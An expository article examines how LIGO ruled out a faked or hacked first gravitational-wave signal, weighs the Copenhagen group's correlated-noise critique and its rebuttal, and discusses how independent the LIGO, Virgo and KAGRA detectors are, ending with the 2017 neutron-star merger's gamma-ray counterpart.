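Light leaving the interferometer falls on two sensors. The control system digitises their readings, combines and filters them, and sends the result to actuators that push the mirrors back towards their set positions. It also records the signal at many points along the way. Physicists know the filters, so they can start from the two sensor readings and calculate what each later record should contain. For the nth signal sent to the actuators, the prediction is

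$$D_n(t)=(A_n * P_A)(t)+(B_n * P_B)(t)$$

where P_A and P_B are the digitised sensor readings, and A_n and B_n are the combined effect of all the filters between each sensor and that actuator. The asterisk means that the filter is applied to the reading. If someone adds a signal partway along, the recorded D_n contains something that the sensors can't account for, and subtracting the prediction exposes it.

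An injection moves the mirror, so the sensors register the motion and the control system responds, but this doesn't hide the injection. In September 2015, the control system's gain, the strength with which it pushes back, was below 1 at frequencies above 40 Hz. If the gain was 0.25, an injector would have to add 1.25 units of motion to leave 1 unit in the arms after the control system's response of 0.25. The injection would therefore be five times as large as the response that physicists can predict from the sensors. Some of the filters also block narrow bands of frequencies almost completely, so an injection with any content in those bands would stand out.

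Evans considered 32 recorded signals. Two were sensor readings, and the other 30 could be calculated from them. All 30 agreed with the calculation, though the match was imperfect in places, partly because the control system adds other signals at one stage to keep the mirror aligned. The differences were too small to hide an injection strong enough to produce GW150914.

LIGO's *Instrument Report in connection with GW150914* (2015) adds that staff traced the signal this way at both observatories. They also found that it appeared in both light sensors and disappeared when they subtracted one reading from the other. A fault in one sensor's electronics would have shown up in that difference.

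### Two deliberate fakes

To check that the method could detect a discrepancy if there was one, Evans repeated the analysis on two injections that LIGO had made in October to imitate GW150914.

The first injection entered the control system partway along. Records from before that point in the system matched the prediction, while those from after it were obviously different. The method could therefore detect this kind of injection and show where it had entered. Evans knew the injection was there, but this hardly matters, because comparing a recorded curve with a calculated one requires little judgment.

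The test missed the second injection, which used the photon calibrator, because every signal in the control system matched the prediction. This was expected because the calibrator moves the mirror directly, much as a gravitational wave would, and the control system responds to both in the same way. But the calibrator has its own light sensor, which clearly recorded the injection. At the time of GW150914, that sensor recorded only the steady tones LIGO uses for calibration.

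Evans claims in the abstract of his note that the analysis rules out "all forms of rogue injections", but his second control shows that this is too strong. The signal-chain test rules out signals added inside the control loop, but physicists need other records to rule out a direct push on a mirror.

### Injection records, clocks and code

The instrument report describes further checks. LIGO's control software has built-in points where staff can add test signals. The team examined the record of every such point at both sites, for 10 seconds on either side of GW150914, and found only the steady tones that LIGO had added intentionally. Both detectors had also been running normally in observing mode for at least 45 minutes on either side of the signal.

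The clocks needed checking because a wrong time stamp at one site could make two unrelated disturbances look simultaneous. The stamps on the incoming data were accurate to within a microsecond, although one set of test signals for the outgoing data at Livingston wasn't running. Separate clocks set directly by GPS satellites confirmed the timing. LIGO reports in another document that the timing signals stayed at their normal values throughout the hour around the detection.

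The team verified the source code running on the control computers at both sites and found no significant anomalies. But when LIGO issued the report on October 16, nobody had yet read the code to look for something malicious. The Open Notebook describes teams examining their software line by line during the months of checking, but it isn't clear that this included the control code.

### Where the measurements ran out

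Together, these records rule out authorised injections, accidental ones through the usual channels, and signals added to the recorded control loop. They can't rule out everything else on Evans's list.

One example is a fault inside the instrument. LIGO found that motion in an auxiliary control loop, which governs distances near the beam splitter, could have produced a signal like GW150914 while being too small for the loop's own sensor to detect. The team considered this very unlikely because the loop acts mainly below 10 Hz. Its gain was about a hundredth at 100 Hz and fell steeply at higher frequencies. This is a good reason, but it relies on how the loop should behave, which the sensor couldn't confirm. The same fault would also have had to produce matching signals at two sites within 7 milliseconds of each other.

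The monitoring of the electrostatic drives, whose electrodes push on the end mirrors, had a larger gap. Each drive had test inputs that were always active, so someone could in principle have connected a device and sent in a signal that bypassed the digital system. Monitors recorded what the drives sent to the mirrors, but they stored only 256 readings a second, which limited them to frequencies up to 128 Hz. GW150914 was strongest at about 150 Hz. According to the instrument report, the monitors also weren't sensitive enough to register a drive signal of the required size. Four of the 30 signals that matched Evans's calculation came from these monitors, so those four matches are weak evidence.

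Staff looked for such a device at Livingston's end stations on September 22 and at Hanford's on September 29, and found nothing connected to the test inputs. According to the site status report, LIGO also reviewed 536 photographs of the electronics and the surrounding halls and found nothing noteworthy. But the inspections took place eight and fifteen days after the signal, so they can't show what was connected when it arrived. LIGO relied on door records to rule out a device that someone had since removed, and those records were better at Hanford than at Livingston.

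Altered data files would leave even less to measure. A forger who knew all the filters could calculate 30 signals that agreed with each other and passed Evans's test. The argument against this is that it would have been extremely difficult. LIGO had changed some of the filters only weeks before, so the forger would have needed up-to-date settings for both detectors. Evans explains that the data go straight from the control system to three separate systems, which generate checksums (short codes that reveal later changes to a file) and compare the copies. A forger would have had to replace files at both observatories and at Caltech, then erase every trace of the changes. Malicious control code would have made replacing files unnecessary, but whoever wrote it would have needed administrator access at both sites and a way to hide or remove the code before anyone inspected it.

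Outsiders were the least likely suspects because they lacked the necessary knowledge. Weiss says that the most likely hacker would have been one of LIGO's own people, and that it took almost two weeks to convince everyone there had been no hacker. He, Reitze and a few others looked for people who knew both the apparatus and the software well enough to plant a signal. They identified four and questioned them all. All four denied doing it, and none had a plausible motive. The denials are weak evidence, because a guilty person would have denied it too.

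Evans concluded that a fake couldn't be ruled out, but that it would have taken a conspiracy among LIGO's most knowledgeable people. That conclusion is reasonable, although it's easy to overestimate how much each added obstacle reduces the chance of a fake. The people who understood the filters best were also likely to have access to the computers and a reason to be in the building. Someone who could overcome one obstacle was therefore more likely than average to be able to overcome the next, which makes a fake more likely than it would be if the obstacles were independent.

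All of these checks also relied on LIGO's own staff and records, so they can't settle the question for someone who thinks the staff were involved in a hoax. In an interview with the physicist Janna Levin, Gizmodo mentions a small group of people who believe the whole discovery was one.

### What later detections add

LIGO repeated the timing checks for GW151226, the weaker merger signal of December 2015. *Timing Witness Signals Indicate Trustworthy Timing for Candidate G270580* records that it did so again for a candidate in January 2017. According to Sowa, the network had detected more than 200 gravitational-wave events by September 2025, most of them mergers of two black holes.

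These detections greatly weaken the original reason for suspicion, which was that fakes were routine and real signals unknown. Real mergers turned out to be common, so it is not surprising that the upgraded detectors found one soon after they began working. Continuing the deception would also have been much harder than planting a single signal, because the conspirators would have had to keep it up for a decade while the staff changed, and eventually involve Virgo and KAGRA, which have their own teams and equipment.

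Strictly, none of this tests GW150914 itself, since someone could have planted one fake shortly before the real signals started to arrive. But the black holes in GW150914 were heavier than physicists expected, which made the signal an odd choice for a forger who wanted to be believed. Later runs found many more black holes of similar mass, so the forger would also have needed a lucky guess about the source.

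Repeated detections are weaker evidence against a mistake that affects all the detectors or their analysis, because such a mistake could recur.

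## Was the first detection correlated noise?

In 2017 a group at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen argued that LIGO had not properly separated its signals from noise. The group accepted that GW150914 stood out clearly in the data from both detectors. But LIGO's limit of one false alarm in 203,000 years came from time slides, which assume that the noise at the two sites is unrelated. If the noise was related, the limit would be unreliable, however much data LIGO had used. In *On the time lags of the LIGO signals* (Creswell, von Hausegger and colleagues, 2017), the group tested this assumption on LIGO's published data and concluded that it failed.

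### Residuals and cross-correlation

A detector's data d consist of the wave g and the noise n. Physicists subtract their predicted waveform h, and what remains is the residual:

$$r=d-h=n+(g-h)$$

If the prediction is exactly right, the residual is pure noise. Hanford and Livingston are about 3,000 km apart, so their residuals should then be uncorrelated.

To check this, the Copenhagen group slid one residual along the other and calculated the correlation at each delay τ:

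$$C(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i (H_i-\bar H)(L_i-\bar L)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (H_i-\bar H)^2\,\sum_i (L_i-\bar L)^2}}$$

Here Lᵢ is a value from Livingston, Hᵢ is the value from Hanford a time τ later, and the bars mark averages. Suppose Livingston gives 1, 2, −1, −2 and Hanford gives −1, −2, 1, 2. The numerator is −10 and the denominator is 10, so C is −1. If Hanford had given 2, −1, −2, 1, the products would cancel and C would be 0.

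GW150914 should give a strongly negative C, because the signal appeared upside down at one site relative to the other. C does not depend on the overall size of the values from either site, so even very faint residuals can be almost perfectly correlated. If every Hanford value in the first example were a hundred times smaller, C would still be −1.

### The Copenhagen critique

With the signal still in the data, Creswell and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 at a delay of about 7 milliseconds, during the 40 milliseconds when the wave was strongest. They then subtracted LIGO's waveform, which should have removed the correlation, but it weakened only to −0.88, at the same delay. In a similar test, making the waveform 10% larger or smaller changed almost nothing.

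They reported the same pattern in 32 seconds of data around the event, nearly all of which is noise. The residuals of two later signals, GW151226 and GW170104, were also correlated at delays close to those of the signals themselves, about 1 and −3 milliseconds. They found two more stretches of data, one shortly before GW150914 and one shortly after, in which the detectors agreed at a 7-millisecond delay, and called them a precursor and an echo.

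This is a serious objection because LIGO's case that GW150914 came from space depended largely on both detectors recording the same shape within 10 milliseconds. If the noise showed the same agreement at the same delay, the agreement would no longer be good evidence of a wave. Creswell and colleagues did not claim that noise had produced GW150914, but they thought LIGO had to explain the correlations before anyone could rely on the detection.

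They supported the argument with two further observations. The first involved the steady tones LIGO adds for calibration, at 34.7 and 35.3 Hz in Livingston and 35.9 and 36.7 Hz in Hanford. During the 0.2 seconds around GW150914, the two sites' tones matched closely if one turned the Livingston data upside down and shifted them by 7 milliseconds.

This is less surprising than it looks, because a tone near 35 Hz repeats about every 28 milliseconds, so some small shift will line up any two such tones. The average frequencies at the two sites differ by about 1.3 Hz, so the best shift drifts through a whole cycle in less than a second. The critics had also lowered their filter's cutoff from 35 to 30 Hz to keep the lowest tone. LIGO's searches give very little weight to such narrow, loud frequency bands.

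### Data without a window

The other observation came from a Fourier transform, which describes a stretch of data as a sum of steady tones. Each tone has a strength and a phase, the point in its cycle where it starts. In random noise the phases should be random, but Creswell and colleagues found clear patterns in them.

The likely cause is how they prepared the data. A Fourier transform treats a stretch of data as if it repeated forever, so if the end doesn't match the beginning, there is a jump where they meet. Describing that jump takes tones at every frequency, with related phases. LIGO's noise is far stronger at low frequencies than in the band where it looks for signals, so the jump can swamp everything else. Analysts avoid this by multiplying the data by a window, a curve that falls smoothly to zero at both ends.

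Green and Moffat deliberately left out the window function in *Extraction of black hole coalescence waveforms from noisy data* (2017) and got phase plots very similar to the critics'. The patterns disappeared when they applied a window. The LIGO and Virgo collaborations made the same comparison in *A guide to LIGO-Virgo detector noise and extraction of transient gravitational-wave signals* (2019). With a window, the phases looked random apart from some clustering near 60 Hz, the frequency of the mains supply.

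The critics had considered whether the edges of the data could account for the effect in the phases, and thought they could not. Two groups have now removed that effect by smoothing the edges, which seems to settle the argument about phases. The correlation between residuals needed a separate explanation, because the critics had calculated it directly from the recorded values.

### The waveform in the published figure

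The explanation begins with a figure in LIGO's discovery paper. The top row shows the filtered data, the second shows a waveform from a numerical simulation of merging black holes, and the third shows the residuals left after subtracting the waveform from the data. The critics used the numbers LIGO released for this figure and described the waveform as the maximum-likelihood one, meaning the one that fits the data best.

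The first detection was not correlated noise. *Investigating the noise residuals around the gravitational wave event GW150914* (Nielsen, Nitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that someone had adjusted the timing, size and phase of a simulated waveform by eye to illustrate the signal. A single simulation typically takes several weeks on a computer cluster, so physicists can't run one for every combination of masses and spins. They use faster approximate models to estimate the properties of a source.

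The collaborations acknowledge in *A guide to LIGO-Virgo detector noise* that the waveform in the figure did not correspond to any sample from their full analysis, although it lay within the range those samples allowed. They also say that they used the figure's narrow frequency filter only to make the signal visible, not in their searches.

The critics should have checked what the waveform was, but their mistake was easy to make, because readers will naturally take a row of residuals in a discovery paper as the result of the discovery analysis. Green and Moffat cite a warning on LIGO's data site that its numerical waveforms were not tuned to match the signals precisely, but they don't say when LIGO posted it.

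### Repeating the test with a better waveform

Nielsen and colleagues repeated the critics' calculation with a best-fit waveform and slightly recalibrated data. The correlation near 7 milliseconds fell from −0.799 to −0.369. (Their starting value differs from −0.88 because they calculated it in a slightly different way.)

The correlation of −0.369 was calculated from only 20 milliseconds of data. When a filter keeps only frequencies between 35 and 350 Hz, that stretch contains about 13 independent values, so unrelated noise will typically give a correlation of around 0.3, positive or negative, which is not much smaller than the one found.

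Nielsen and colleagues measured this more carefully. They calculated about 100,000 correlations from simulated noise that was uncorrelated between the sites, and about 10,000 from real data recorded within a few minutes of the event. In each case they took the strongest correlation at delays between about 6.5 and 7.5 milliseconds. Noise alone matched the correlation from the published figure about once in 1,000 tries, but matched the one from the best-fit waveform about 40% of the time. The real and simulated noise gave very similar results.

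They then tried a window three times as long, an earlier start and a narrower range of frequencies. The correlation moved to other delays and sometimes changed sign, but it never became significant.

They also point out, correctly, that LIGO did not calculate the significance of GW150914 from residuals. But this doesn't answer the critics, because the time slides LIGO used instead would have missed correlated noise. The new residual test is the better reply.

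Green and Moffat looked for correlated noise by summing the correlations between the detectors over 255 overlapping 32-second stretches of data, and found no sign of any. This contradicts the critics' claim that the noise around the event had the same delay between detectors as the event.

They also extracted the wave without a template, using only the fact that its frequency should change smoothly over time. The result had a correlation of 0.985 with LIGO's waveform. But they took the existence and time of the signal as given, so this checks its shape and is not an independent detection.

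The collaborations tested whether the best-fit residuals followed the bell curve expected of ordinary noise, and got probabilities of 0.15 at Hanford and 0.11 at Livingston, neither of which is unusual. This test does little to settle the dispute because it checks each site separately, and two sets of noise can each look ordinary and still be identical.

A more relevant test uses BayesWave, the program that removed the glitch from GW170817. After physicists subtract the best-fit waveform, BayesWave searches the residuals for anything that a single wave passing through all the detectors could explain. *Investigating the relation between gravitational wave tests of general relativity* (2021) reports that in 200 trials on simulated noise for three detectors, the program typically found a leftover SNR of up to about 5. GW150914 had an SNR of 24. Power is proportional to the square of the SNR,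 so correlated noise weak enough to pass this test would have only about 4% of the signal's power. None of the eleven events from the first two observing runs left significant shared power in its residuals.

### The critics' answer

Jackson, Liu and Naselsky (2019) were not persuaded. In *Noise residuals for GW150914 using maximum likelihood and numerical relativity templates*, they first objected to the best-fit waveform, which described a black hole with a spin of 0.977, where 1 is the physical limit. That spin was higher than in 99.6% of the other waveforms from the same analysis, and much higher than the spins in LIGO's published figure.

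This matters less than it seems to, because a waveform can be good enough to subtract even if some of its parameters are wrong. The spin in the best-fit waveform points almost at right angles to the axis of the orbit, but GW150914's orbit was nearly face-on to Earth, and the collaborations explain that the detectors could barely measure that part of the spin. Jackson and colleagues themselves compare two best-fit waveforms whose parameters differ by 2% to 200%, and the waveforms are nearly identical.

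Next, they adjusted the waveform's timing, size and phase separately at each site. The correlation between the residuals strengthened to −0.48, or to −0.60 if the 40-millisecond stretch started 10 milliseconds later. But the adjustment hardly improved the fit. The waveform's correlation with the data went from 0.893 to 0.894 at Hanford and from 0.842 to 0.844 at Livingston. If such a small change can affect the residuals that much, their correlation is too unstable to support a strong conclusion.

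Jackson and colleagues also disputed the 40% probability. Nielsen and colleagues had counted correlations of both signs, although only a negative one would match the wave. Correcting this would roughly halve the figure, to 20%, which would still be unremarkable. But Jackson and colleagues thought that the delay should count as well. If the residuals are unrelated, the strongest negative correlation could occur anywhere between −10 and 10 milliseconds, so the probability that it falls within Δt of the signal's own delay is

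$$p=\frac{2\,\Delta t}{20\ \text{ms}}$$

After their adjustment, Δt was 0.06 milliseconds, which gives a probability of less than 1%. They concluded that the noise correlations were about 99% likely to be genuine.

That doesn't follow, because a result that chance would produce 1% of the time is not 99% likely to have some other cause. The calculation also leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is that the subtracted waveform is slightly wrong. A little of the real wave would then remain in both residuals and correlate them at exactly the signal's delay between the detectors, even if the noise is unrelated.

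### Noise or leftover signal

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If the leftover wave has a typical size m at each site and the noise a typical size n, the expected correlation is

$$C=-\frac{m^2}{m^2+n^2}$$

A leftover as large as the noise gives a correlation of −0.5, and one twice as large gives −0.8. Chance correlations can then strengthen or weaken it.

Jackson and colleagues demonstrated the effect themselves. They added a simulated signal to 50 stretches of real noise and subtracted a slightly different waveform. In one stretch, the noise alone had a correlation of about −0.75 near 7 milliseconds, and the mismatch strengthened it to about −0.9. When they exaggerated the mismatch, almost all the stretches showed a strong correlation at the signal's delay. They also write that correlated residuals are enough to reject a proposed waveform. The published figure does justify rejecting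 the waveform, but not the detection.

The two later signals also fit this explanation. Leftover signal would have the same delay between the detectors as the signal it came from, and those delays were 7 milliseconds for one signal, 1 for the next and −3 for the third. There is no reason to expect a disturbance that affected both detectors to match all three.

The precursor is harder to explain this way, because the filtered waveform is very weak at that point. None of the 37,240 waveforms that Jackson and colleagues tried removed it. The critics estimated the significance of the precursor and echo at about 0.5%, but did not say whether they had allowed for the number of places they searched. Half a second contains 25 separate windows of 20 milliseconds. If the 0.5% applies to a single window, chance would produce at least one such peak in about 12% of searches, although two would be much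 rarer. Even if the precursor were real, it would be a faint feature more than a tenth of a second before the peak of GW150914 and could not account for the signal.

By 2019 the critics said their paper neither endorsed nor challenged the black hole merger. They still considered the interpretation open, but the evidence by then supported the detection much better than it supported correlated noise.

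Very loud signals from recent years add little to this dispute. If a waveform is wrong by a fixed percentage, the residual left after subtracting it grows with the signal, while the noise stays the same. Correlated residuals from a loud signal would therefore first suggest an inaccurate waveform or calibration. GW250207, the loud signal of February 2025, is even less useful here because physicists had already used it to calibrate Hanford's data.

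The critics were more successful in getting LIGO to explain its work. In 2017 they complained that important details of the analysis were not public, including LIGO's cleaned version of the 32 seconds of data around GW150914. *A guide to LIGO-Virgo detector noise* answers their claims directly, and the collaborations released the code for many of its figures, along with a notebook that works through the main steps. Nielsen and colleagues published their waveform and residuals. They also gave the critics their programs, which Jackson and colleagues then used to argue against Nielsen's group.

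## How independent are the detectors of one another?

Two detectors confirm each other only if their noise is unrelated. The Copenhagen group was right about this, although the evidence did not support its suspicions about GW150914. Initial LIGO had two interferometers at Hanford, one with 4 km arms and a less sensitive one with 2 km arms. They shared the site's ground and weather, so their noise was related and one disturbance could produce triggers in both.

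In *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo*, Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2010) searched data from 2007, including data from the two Hanford detectors. Time slides can't measure noise that two detectors share, so the team shifted only the data from Livingston and Virgo and kept the Hanford pair aligned. They discarded periods when only the Hanford detectors were running, and excluded coincidences between those two alone from their limits on the merger rate.

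It still checked the loudest of these coincidences, and the one that stood out was the simulated inspiral whose Livingston trigger the earthquake veto had removed. Both Hanford detectors had recorded it, but nobody could reliably calculate how often noise at Hanford would produce such a coincidence.

### The cost of a small correlation

Suppose each of two detectors has a probability p of failing, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If the failures are unrelated, ρ is 0, and if the detectors always fail together, it is 1. The chance that both fail is

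$$P(\text{both fail})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each detector fails with probability p = 0.01 and the failures are uncorrelated, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 adds 0.00099 to that chance, making it about eleven times larger. If one detector has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is then about 11% instead of 1%.

A given correlation between detectors matters more when failures are rare. Livingston had about 31 loud glitches an hour early in O4, so the chance of one in any given 20 milliseconds was about one in 5,800. If Hanford had the same rate, a correlation of only 0.001 would make joint glitches nearly seven times as common as if the detectors were independent. Halving the glitch rate at both detectors would cut the rate of chance coincidences to a quarter, but if the correlation stayed the same, it would cut the excess due to correlation only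 to about a half.

A failure need not be a glitch. It can also be a design flaw, a software bug or a bad decision, so there are several kinds of independence to check:

- Noise: a disturbance at one detector doesn't tend to coincide with one at the other.
- Design: the detectors don't have the same flaws in their hardware.
- Analysis: separate programs, with different assumptions, produce the results.
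- People: those who judge one detector's data have no stake in the other's and don't know what it recorded.

### Virgo and KAGRA compared with LIGO

Hanford and Livingston are far enough apart that most of their noise is unrelated, but they have the same design and belong to one organisation. In their third observing run (O3), they also had the same fault. Ocean storms shook the ground, which moved each end mirror relative to the mass hanging behind it, and light scattered between the two. *GWTC-5.0: An Introduction* (2026), by the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, reports that a change to the controls reduced this noise at Livingston on January 7, 2020, and at Hanford a week later.

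A shared flaw like this does less damage than shared noise. It gives both detectors the same type of glitch, but usually at different times, and time slides can measure how often such glitches coincide by chance. The flaw is dangerous if something triggers it at both sites at once.

Virgo and KAGRA differ from LIGO in more ways. The table gives each detector's sensitivity as its range, which is the average distance at which it would record a merger of two typical neutron stars with a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.

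| | LIGO (each detector) | Virgo | KAGRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Washington and Louisiana | near Pisa, Italy | underground in the Kamioka mine, Japan |
| Arm length | 4 km | 3 km | 3 km |
| Mirrors | fused silica | fused silica | sapphire, designed to run very cold |
| Fibres holding the mirrors | fused silica | steel in O2, fused silica since O3 | sapphire |
| Range in O4, in light-years | 520 to 550 million | about 170 million | about 4 million |

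Different groups built the detectors with money from different countries. But some of the difference between Virgo and LIGO was accidental. Virgo was supposed to use silica fibres in O2, but they kept breaking, so it used steel wires instead.

The designs have since become more alike, because physicists who want the best sensitivity tend to adopt the same solutions. By O4, LIGO and Virgo both had silica fibres and used squeezed light, which reduces quantum noise. Virgo had also installed a signal-recycling mirror at its output, which LIGO had used since O1.

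In Virgo's optical layout, this mirror made the interferometer so hard to control that Virgo missed the first part of O4. Its staff eventually misaligned the mirror on purpose, which increased the range but made the squeezed light ineffective. Both LIGO detectors ran during that part of O4, so here the difference in design kept a problem at one detector from stopping the others. Other faults affected both designs. LIGO replaced mirrors at both its sites because tiny spots on them absorbed too much light, and Virgo replaced one for the same reason in 2025.

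### Shared standards, software and models

The calibration of the detectors has also become less independent, this time on purpose. In O2, Virgo measured the motion of its mirrors against the wavelength of its main laser. When the mirrors swing freely, the output goes from bright to dark and back each time a mirror moves half a wavelength, so physicists can work out the motion by counting these cycles. LIGO relied on photon calibrators and checked their power sensors against a sensor called the Gold Standard, which the US national standards laboratory calibrates every year.

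Virgo adopted photon calibrators as its reference for O3. *The Advanced Virgo Photon Calibrators* (Estevez, Lagabbe and colleagues, 2020) reports that Virgo's reference sensor disagreed with the Gold Standard at Hanford by almost 4%. Correcting Virgo's sensor kept its photon calibrators from introducing a bias of 3.92%.

*Fiducial displacements with improved accuracy for the global network of gravitational wave detectors* (Bhattacharjee, Lecoeuche et al., 2020) describes how each observatory now has a working copy calibrated against the Gold Standard. This reduces relative errors between detectors, which helps analysts locate a source by comparing the signal's strength at different sites. But an error in the Gold Standard now affects every detector that relies on it, and comparing the detectors would not reveal it.

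For most purposes this is a good trade. Physicists lost a check on the absolute scale, but Virgo restored one by making its Newtonian calibrator the reference for O4, because that device doesn't rely on measuring light.

The analysis is also partly shared. *GWTC-5.0: Observations* (2026), which lists the signals found between April 2024 and January 2025, uses four pipelines, which can disagree sharply. For a candidate that Livingston and Virgo recorded on July 16, 2024, GstLAL estimated that noise would produce something similar less than once in 100,000 years, while PyCBC estimated 3.5 times a year.

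Such disagreement shows that the pipelines are not copies of one another, but they all start from the same calibrated strain. Three of the four also search for predicted waveforms, so all three could miss a signal unlike any of those waveforms. The fourth, cWB-BBH, makes much weaker assumptions about a signal's shape. The Big Dog exercise also led to shared libraries of code and waveform models. Many people can check these libraries for mistakes, but any mistake they miss will affect everyone who uses the libraries.

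### Noise that reaches every site

Detectors that are far apart still share some noise. Lightning sends out radio waves that travel around the Earth between the ground and the electrically charged upper atmosphere. Light can circle the Earth about 7.5 times a second, and waves near that frequency reinforce themselves on each trip. This produces faint magnetic oscillations, called Schumann resonances, at about 8, 14 and 20 Hz and higher frequencies. These occur everywhere on Earth, so they can affect detectors on different continents at the same time.

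They are far too weak to imitate a loud merger like GW150914, but they matter in searches for a steady background of gravitational waves from many distant sources. Physicists look for this background by multiplying two detectors' outputs together and averaging the result over months. In the simplest case, unrelated noise leaves an average correlation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2BT}}$$

where B is the range of frequencies and T the observing time. For 100 Hz and a year, this is about one part in 80,000. A magnetic disturbance that supplied a similar share of the noise power at both sites could therefore look like a gravitational-wave background. Averaging for longer doesn't help, because it reduces only the unrelated noise.

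Two detectors at one site should be the best pair for finding a gravitational-wave background, since every wave reaches both at once, but they also share noise. *Searching for stochastic gravitational waves using data from the two co-located LIGO Hanford detectors* (2014) reports such a search with data from S5. Between 40 and 460 Hz, the physicists could not remove enough of the shared noise to measure a background or even set a reliable upper limit. They warned that global magnetic fields might cause similar trouble for more sensitive detectors far apart.

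Physicists estimate this noise from magnetometer readings and the measured coupling to each detector, so calibration errors like the one LIGO corrected in Livingston's magnetometers in 2025 affect the estimate.

### What Virgo added in 2017

Virgo joined O2 on August 1, 2017, for the last month of the run. On August 14, it and the two LIGO detectors recorded GW170814, the first black hole merger that three detectors observed together. Virgo's range was only about a third of LIGO's, so the LIGO pair still supplied most of the evidence that the signal was real. In two respects, though, Virgo was a more independent check in 2017 than in O3. Its mirrors still hung from steel wires, and Estevez and colleagues' account shows that its calibration did not yet depend on the Gold Standard.

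A third site also helps to locate a source. If a wave arrives at two detectors a time Δt apart, the angle θ between its direction and the line joining them is given by

$$\cos\theta=\frac{c\,\Delta t}{D}$$

where D is the distance between the detectors. For GW150914, the delay was 6.9 milliseconds out of a possible 10, so θ was about 46°. That leaves a whole ring of possible directions, although the strength and shape of the signals make some parts of it more likely than others. A delay measured at a third site gives another ring, which usually crosses the first at two points.

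Virgo recorded almost no signal from GW170817, the neutron-star merger detected three days later, and this helped to locate the source near one of Virgo's blind spots. An interferometer measures the difference in length between its arms, and a wave that arrives level with the ground from exactly halfway between them changes both arms equally. There are four such directions, and the detector is nearly blind around each.

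Virgo was about 30% as sensitive as Livingston, so a source equally well placed for both detectors, with an SNR of 25 at Livingston, should have had an SNR of about 7.5 at Virgo. The signal was strong in LIGO but almost absent at Virgo, so the source probably lay near one of Virgo's blind directions. This ruled out much of the region of sky that the LIGO data allowed, and telescopes then found the source in the remaining area.

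The argument depends on knowing that Virgo was working. A fault could also have hidden the signal, and analysts would then have sent astronomers to the wrong part of the sky. Virgo had recorded another merger, GW170814, three days earlier, so analysts knew it could detect one.

### The network in O4 and since

In the second part of O4, from April 2024 to January 2025, the two LIGO detectors and Virgo were all running 31% of the time. Of the 104 strongest candidates, 75 came from those periods. Virgo again helped mainly to locate sources. GW250114, the loudest signal yet, had an SNR of 77, but Virgo was not observing, and the area of sky that probably contained the source covered 42 square degrees. GW240615 had about a third of that SNR, but all three detectors recorded it, and the area was only 6 square degrees.

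Virgo was much less useful as a replacement for a missing LIGO detector, because a pair can search only about as far as its less sensitive detector can. Virgo and Livingston observed without Hanford for 64 days. The two LIGO detectors covered almost ten times as much in 22 days without Virgo, by the collaborations' rough measure of volume searched and time spent.

KAGRA has the most distinctive design in the network, but it has not been sensitive enough to provide a useful check on ordinary detections. It observed for four weeks at the start of O4, with a range not much greater than the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. At that sensitivity, even GW250114 would have had an SNR of only about 0.4. On January 1, 2024, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake damaged ten of KAGRA's vibration isolators, and repairs continued until October. *LVK announces an update of the observing schedule*, from EGO, the observatory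 that hosts Virgo, reports that KAGRA aimed to rejoin before the end of O4 with a range of around 33 million light-years, about a sixteenth of LIGO's.

The O4 observing run ended on November 18, 2025, and the detectors have been undergoing upgrades since. The collaborations plan a six-month run next, but published start dates differ. *LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA Observing Run Plans* gives late October or mid-November 2026, with Virgo and KAGRA joining when they can. The Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics' *Astronomy with gravitational waves* gives mid-January 2027, possibly with only two of the three LIGO and Virgo detectors at first.

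A third LIGO detector is under construction in India. It will add a distant site and new staff, but it will use Advanced LIGO's design, so it may also have that design's flaws.

### Does publishing together weaken the check?

LIGO and Virgo were publishing joint searches before the first detection, and KAGRA formally joined them in 2019. Arguably, this gives up much of the benefit of having separate detectors. Weber's claims failed in the 1970s partly because rival groups published their own results and had no reason to protect his. Today no detector team publishes its own conclusion about each signal before learning what the others found. Adding more people to a joint analysis doesn't fix this. Hundreds of scientists from LIGO and Virgo worked on the Big Dog, for example, and nobody noticed that the signal at one detector was upside down.

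The counterargument is that separate verdicts would often be worthless. Virgo barely registered GW170817, and this was informative only because analysts could compare its data with LIGO's. Alone, Virgo's data would have looked like ordinary noise. Joint analysis can also expose a detector's errors, as when the signal GW240925 independently confirmed the calibration error at Hanford. Weber's rivals could work alone because each had a detector comparable to his, whereas Virgo has had about a third of LIGO's range.

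The case for joint analysis is stronger, but joint analysis doesn't require everyone to reach a joint conclusion. Publishing together mainly reduces the independence of the people who interpret the data, while the noise at each site stays as independent as before. Independent interpretation is possible without splitting up the collaborations, because they release their data and outside groups can run their own searches and disagree in print. But those groups usually start with strain data that the collaborations have already calibrated, so they can inherit any calibration error.

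## What did telescopes confirm in 2017, and when has such confirmation been doubtful?

Telescopes can check a gravitational-wave detection without using strain data. When two neutron stars merge, some of their matter should escape and glow, so astronomers can look for light from the same event, which they call a counterpart. A mistake in LIGO's calibration or software can't create that light. Astronomers confidently accept one counterpart, for GW170817, the neutron-star merger detected on August 17, 2017. Several other claimed counterparts are much less convincing.

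### August 17, 2017

The waves from GW170817 stayed in the detectors' frequency range for about 100 seconds and ended with the merger at 12:41:04 UTC. About 1.7 seconds later, a burst of gamma rays reached Fermi, a NASA satellite. Fermi's Gamma-ray Burst Monitor covers about 70% of the sky at any moment, and the Earth blocks the rest. Software on the satellite detected the burst, and an automatic notice went out to astronomers 14 seconds later.

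*Multi-messenger Observations of a Binary Neutron Star Merger* (2017) reports that LIGO's real-time search registered the signal about six minutes after the gamma-ray burst, and only at Hanford, because of the glitch at Livingston. LIGO and Virgo had never sent out a rapid alert based on one detector, but the time of the signal matched that of the burst, and they told astronomers about both within 41 minutes of the merger. When physicists reanalysed the data with Livingston included, the combined signal-to-noise ratio was 32.4, compared with 24 for GW150914, and the false-alarm rate was below one in 80,000 years.

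The alerts prompted a search of data from INTEGRAL, a European satellite, which had recorded a pulse lasting a tenth of a second. The pulse was weak evidence by itself. *Observation of the second LIGO/Virgo event connected with binary neutron star merger* (2019) reports 65 pulses at least as strong in 155,000 seconds of INTEGRAL data, or about one every 40 minutes, many of them from charged particles hitting the detector. Nobody would have reported the INTEGRAL pulse as a gamma-ray burst if Fermi had not recorded a much clearer one at the same moment.

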